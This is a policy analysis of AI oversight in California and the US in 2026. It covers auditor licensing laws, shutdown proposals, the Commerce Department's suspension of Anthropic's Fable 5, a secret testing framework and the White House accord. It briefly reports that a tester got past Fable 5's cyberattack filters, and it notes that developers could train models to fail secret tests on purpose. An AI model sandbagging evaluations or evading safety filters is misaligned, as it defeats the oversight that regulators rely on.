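OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The California laws do not require OpenAI to hire an auditor, so supporting them committed it to little. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting requirements. SB 813 partly addresses this concern because it directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept earlier audits that meet its requirements.

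The Senate's January 2026 analysis of SB 813 did not list Anthropic as a supporter or an opponent. Anthropic's own policy favours third-party review, but that is not a position on the bill. The analysis still listed the consumer lawyers and most of the advocacy groups that had objected in 2025 as opponents, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined them. The final law meets the opponents' main demand by giving developers no immunity, but it does not include the compulsory regulation that some of them wanted instead.

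StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois had already made outside audits compulsory. A regulatory market needs both rules about who may be an auditor, which are more detailed in California, and a rule that creates work for auditors, like the one in Illinois.

### Proposals to make verification compulsory

Newsom's order also asked the Government Operations Agency whether the state should place IVOs inside developers' offices, have them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and require a tested way to shut down a model. The agency published its recommendations in November 2026, after consulting four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. The proposals bring California much closer to the original idea of a regulatory market.

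Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence.

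The agency also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. Assignment would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would end the competition for clients that was supposed to improve auditors' methods. The state would need another way to reward good work, such as giving more assignments to IVOs that find faults others miss. Attempts to reform the credit-rating industry suggest that assignment could be politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board to assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law ordered only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced such a system.

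Another recommendation would let officials halt a model when there is strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate the causes and update its safety guidance, an example of diagnostic monitoring. The deadline for developers to report critical incidents under SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks, would also shorten from 15 days to 48 hours.

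None of this will be binding unless the legislature passes it into law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026. If they make audits compulsory before California has enough qualified IVOs, developers may face long delays or the state may have to accept weak auditors. Requiring audits first for the models that pose the greatest risks would reduce that problem.

### The four questions

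1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? The legislature passed both laws and told the Government Operations Agency to set the criteria for IVOs. Each IVO proposes its own methods for assessing risk. The 2025 bill would have given private bodies far more power, including the power to issue certificates that protected developers in court.
2. What information comes back, and who sees it? IVOs will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance. SB 813 does not make them disclose their findings on particular models. The November proposals would give regulators those findings in full.
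3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? The agency revises its criteria after consulting working groups, without a vote of the legislature. An IVO can change its methods but must report the change. Only the legislature can make audits compulsory or give them more weight in court.
4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? The agency will be able to suspend or remove an IVO, and to strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. A developer faces no penalty under either law for refusing an audit or ignoring its findings. If its model causes harm, a court can consider the audit along with the other evidence.

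## Voluntary model testing and the White House accord in the United States

California officials want the power to halt a dangerous AI model, subject to challenge in court. The federal government already stopped two models in June 2026 with an unpublished letter. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme for developers. The agencies have since finished the scheme and kept it confidential. In September, six companies signed a one-page accord in which they promised internal checks and outside audits, with the first deadlines at the end of the year.

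### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

The administration began to change course after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides when a model is dangerous enough to be a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework, which agencies would design with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners,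 who would get early access so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorize any compulsory licence or approval before release, but it also does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model may be available only to trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer.

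| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some trusted partners, and OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Mythos 5 stays limited to approved US organisations |
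| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release |
| Early August | Agencies finish the voluntary framework, which the White House does not publish |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the accord |

The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

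Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The public learned the reasons mainly from the two sides' arguments in the press, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past the filters meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find too.

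More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, but without the government's evidence, outsiders could not tell whether officials had prevented an attack or overreacted. According to the think tank CEPA, American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, which makes the missing explanation more important. The first review may have overlooked something, or the government may have changed how much risk it would accept.

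Commerce did not publish its reasons for lifting the restrictions either. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. The next developer has no official text showing whether the same promises would be enough.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limit, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term norm. Less than two weeks after the announcement, the government let OpenAI go ahead with a wider release. No published rule had required the delay or given the grounds for ending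 it.

### What ordinary rule-making requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most federal agencies make binding rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the law that allows it to act. Anyone may send written comments. The agency must consider them and publish its reasons with the final rule, and courts expect it to answer the important objections. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication. People may also petition the agency to change or repeal it.

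People harmed by the rule can usually sue. A judge may strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted in a way that was "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance by ignoring evidence against its decision. The agency must defend the rule with the record it had when it decided, which discourages it from inventing reasons later.

| | Ordinary rule | Voluntary framework | Letter of 12 June |
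|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published proposal | No published text | None before it took effect |
| Comment | Open to anyone | The order provides for developers only | None |
| Reasons | Published with the rule | None published | No details of the concern |
| Court review | Broad | Little to challenge, since nobody has to take part | Narrow |

Because the voluntary framework formally binds nobody, it avoids the Act. If a developer agrees to delay a model, no official has issued an order that a judge could cancel. Trump's order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The accord is even further outside the Act's reach because the Act does not apply to the president.

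The letter did bind Anthropic, but Congress has exempted most of the Commerce Department's work on export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rule-making and court review. The exemption is in *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024), a section of the 2018 law on export controls. Before amending the export regulations, the president must explain the proposed changes to two congressional committees, but a letter to one company under the existing regulations presumably does not count as an amendment.

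A court can still ask whether the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a group of countries including Russia and China, but the letter covered people from every foreign country and named no military use. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model itself, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, and courts are generally reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in effect.

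The Administrative Procedure Act would not have guaranteed the public a comment period. Agencies can skip notice and comment in an emergency if they explain why, and military and foreign affairs are exempt. A letter to a single company might also count as an individual decision, which does not require public comment under the Act. The loss of court review is more serious, because a judge could have made the department produce its evidence while still allowing it to act the same day.

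Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the value of that review. In February and March 2026, after a quarrel over the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance, the administration declared the company a military supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to hand over the record behind its decision. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim." A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). No court has examined the record behind the Fable order in the same way.

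### A licence without a licensing law

Conner (2026), of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare. Conner points out that nobody outside a small circle knows which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a participating developer may also share a model with a foreign government. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues from a sequence of events in which the government set a secret standard, punished Anthropic under a different law, and then asked OpenAI to hold back its product. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government punish Anthropic.

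People with different politics reached the same conclusion. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the June order an involuntary system of prior approval. The paper came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, instead describes the scheme as formalizing an existing industry practice, since OpenAI and others were already giving trusted cybersecurity specialists early access to new models. A developer can still release a model without asking permission and faces no legal penalty for doing so. This is a fair account of the order on its own, but it became much less convincing after 12 June.

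Developers now have to worry about the government's permission, but they do not get the security that a licence normally brings. A licensed company usually knows the conditions it must meet, gets reasons if officials refuse, and can rely on its licence until it is properly revoked. Anthropic had put Fable 5 through a government review and still lost the right to offer it abroad a few days after launch.

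It is hard to establish how often officials have intervened since the summer. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal minimum standards, writes that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases under unspecified criteria, but nobody has published a list of the affected releases. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to release the framework. In a coalition letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish it, and several senators also sent questions. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

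Reporters have learned that the framework covers closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service, and does not restrict open models after release. The most capable Chinese models are open, so the framework mainly reaches the American companies that were already talking to the government. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard in July.

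### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of control:

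1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

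The layers resemble the way large companies control their accounts. They should make it harder for managers to ignore a warning, because two other groups would also receive it. But accountants check the books against detailed standards that someone else wrote, while under the accord the companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The accord prescribes no testing method and sets no maximum level of risk. As in Illinois, a company with weak controls could therefore pass its audit.

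The board committee may also have limited independence. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as with California's verification organizations.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is one of the six companies.

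The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the accord. A late company would probably face awkward questions from reporters and officials. Outsiders can at least see whether a company has taken the end-of-year steps, such as naming an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to see whether its internal standards are any good.

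Companies that break their commitments might face consequences under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken promises about privacy as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the new task force. A missed deadline alone would hardly be enough for a deception case, but a company that advertised its compliance without having hired an auditor could conceivably face one. The commission would have to show that the claim misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

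The government could also retaliate informally, by delaying a release or withholding contracts. This threat may well influence the companies more than the accord does. It is a poor substitute for a stated penalty, because officials could use it or withhold it regardless of whether a company kept its promises.

### Speed, secrecy and learning first

The administration can make a serious case for acting this way. Commerce had Fable 5 offline within hours, while the European Commission had announced no findings about the summer's break-ins by early December. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as Sacks believed, a comment period would have given attackers weeks to use it.

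There are also good reasons to keep some tests secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain unrepaired software flaws, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them on purpose. But a government can keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure. Without helping hackers, it could state who decides, how long a decision takes, what kinds of ability matter and how a company can object, and report each year how many models it tested and delayed. The US government's testers already publish some findings, such as a May 2026 estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models.

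The companies mainly argue that governments should learn before they legislate. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further and prefers standards that practitioners refine through experience. It warns that a licensing system could become a barrier that protects today's leading companies.

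Secret cooperation between the government and those companies could create the same barrier. Just Security's article on the June order argues that early access gives trusted partners a commercial advantage, and that a few developers and officials will decide who those partners are. Smaller companies cannot read the criteria they would have to meet. Large companies may prefer this arrangement to a public rule as long as they trust their influence in Washington.

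Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the task force. He has cited finance as an example to follow because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. The commission's record in supervising Bear Stearns before 2008 makes this precedent less reassuring.

In an essay published days before Anthropic received the June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government used that power in the letter, but without those protections.

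### Keeping options open, and the trouble with approval

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI offer a more systematic argument for waiting, which they call "radical optionality". Nobody knows how powerful AI will become or which dangers will prove real, so strict rules adopted today may be wrong. But a government that only waits may lack the staff, information and legal powers to respond in time. Bullock and Winter therefore want governments to be cautious about restrictions but invest heavily in their ability to act, by hiring experts, requiring developers to share information, protecting whistleblowers and writing laws that officials can adapt quickly.

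Parts of the American system fit this advice. The NSA's tests and the early access to models should teach officials a good deal before any permanent rule exists. But the knowledge stays within the executive branch. Congress can't use test results it hasn't seen to write a better law, and a new president could abandon the scheme in a day. Keeping options open also has to include the option of leaving a product alone, and that option is less credible when officials can withdraw it without publishing a reason.

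In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined the opposite approach, approval regulation. Under this approach, a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments, and the government uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the product. Carpenter and Ezell found several reasons why simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly.

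One difficulty with approving AI models the way drugs are approved is defining the product. A drug is a fixed substance, while a developer can retrain a model, change its filters or connect it to new software after approval. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, officials objected to a weakness in the filters around the model. Approval of the original model and filters would have meant little once somebody found a way past the filters.

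Drug trials also measure harms to the people who take the drug, and researchers can define those harms in advance. Nobody has a complete list of the harms AI could cause, and some, such as those from a cyberattack, may reach people who never used the model. Finally, responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build products on the model and their customers, so testing only one of them misses much of the risk.

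Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for good. They expect that better tests and experience with lighter regulation could solve some of these problems. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly points out that the June order rejects an "FDA for AI" but builds the measuring system that one would need. In practice, the government has taken on the hardest part of approval, deciding which models are safe enough, but has left out procedures that make drug approval easier to accept, such as the FDA giving drug companies it rejects reasons and a chance to appeal.

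### Too secret to be experimentalist

The American system is iterative. Between June and December 2026, the administration issued an order, imposed and lifted an export restriction, wrote a framework, signed an accord and added deadlines. There is much less evidence that the system compares results, which it would need to do to be experimentalist.

The NSA's role is promising because the agency applies its own tests to different companies' models, which may give it the common measure that the EU's Code of Practice lacks. A developer could not make its model look safer by choosing an easy test, as the invented firm Alder did. The agency may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If it did so regularly, they could question weak methods and copy good safeguards, but nothing on the public record shows that this happens.

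The export letter looks like a penalty default, and it is more credible than most because the government was willing to use it against a leading American company. But a penalty default works only if people know how to avoid it, as builders do under the Endangered Species Act. Anthropic had cooperated with a pre-release review, and nobody has published what else it should have done. The lesson for other developers is to stay on good terms with officials, which may have little to do with making models safer.

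The changes also respond mostly to single events and private negotiations. When Commerce lifted its restrictions, it could have practiced diagnostic monitoring by explaining what had gone wrong with Fable 5's filters and what other developers should check. Because it published neither the rule nor this explanation, the arrangement is closer to a series of bargains than to an experiment. The arrangement could still become an experiment if the task force's report, due around the start of February 2027, contains evidence from the tests and the administration changes the framework in response.

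### Proposals before Congress

Several proposals would give the system a basis in law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. A developer that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, so elected representatives would decide what to do with the results.

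The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the government's power to restrict a model. The Center wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. It would give the Commerce Department a stronger legal basis for an order like the one against Fable 5, but would not by itself require the department to explain such an order.

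ARI has drafted the most detailed alternative. Under its plan, named senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency that would have to support any lasting restriction with an independently confirmed finding and a written decision. Under either plan, Commerce could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to defend the decision within days or weeks, and Anthropic could have answered the evidence.

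Congress may also override the state laws that enforce developers' safety frameworks. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked his advisers to draft national legislation. Supporters of overriding state laws reasonably argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules for the same model.

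The effect would depend on what replaced the state laws. ARI would let a developer satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules by complying with federal law, but states could still demand more. The whole federal scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress cancelled the state rules without replacing them, the accord and an unpublished framework would be the main American rules written specifically for frontier AI. Trump has ruled out federal regulation, so supporters of a stricter law might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

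### The four questions

1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? Officials wrote the testing framework under a presidential order that provides for developers' help and nobody else's. Six companies and the president agreed the accord, and the companies will write its standards. Congress authorized export controls in 2018, but it has never voted on a system for approving AI models.
2. What information comes back, and who sees it? The government gets early access to models and its own test results, which it may share with developers. Under the accord, auditors report to the companies' boards. The public has seen the order and the accord, but not the framework, the threshold or the evidence against Fable 5.
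3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? The administration can change the framework without notice, comment or published reasons. The companies can revise their standards among themselves. Congress could replace the whole arrangement by passing a law.
4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline or for causing harm. The Commerce Department can restrict a model through export controls, as it did for nineteen days in June, and a company has only narrow grounds on which to challenge it in court.
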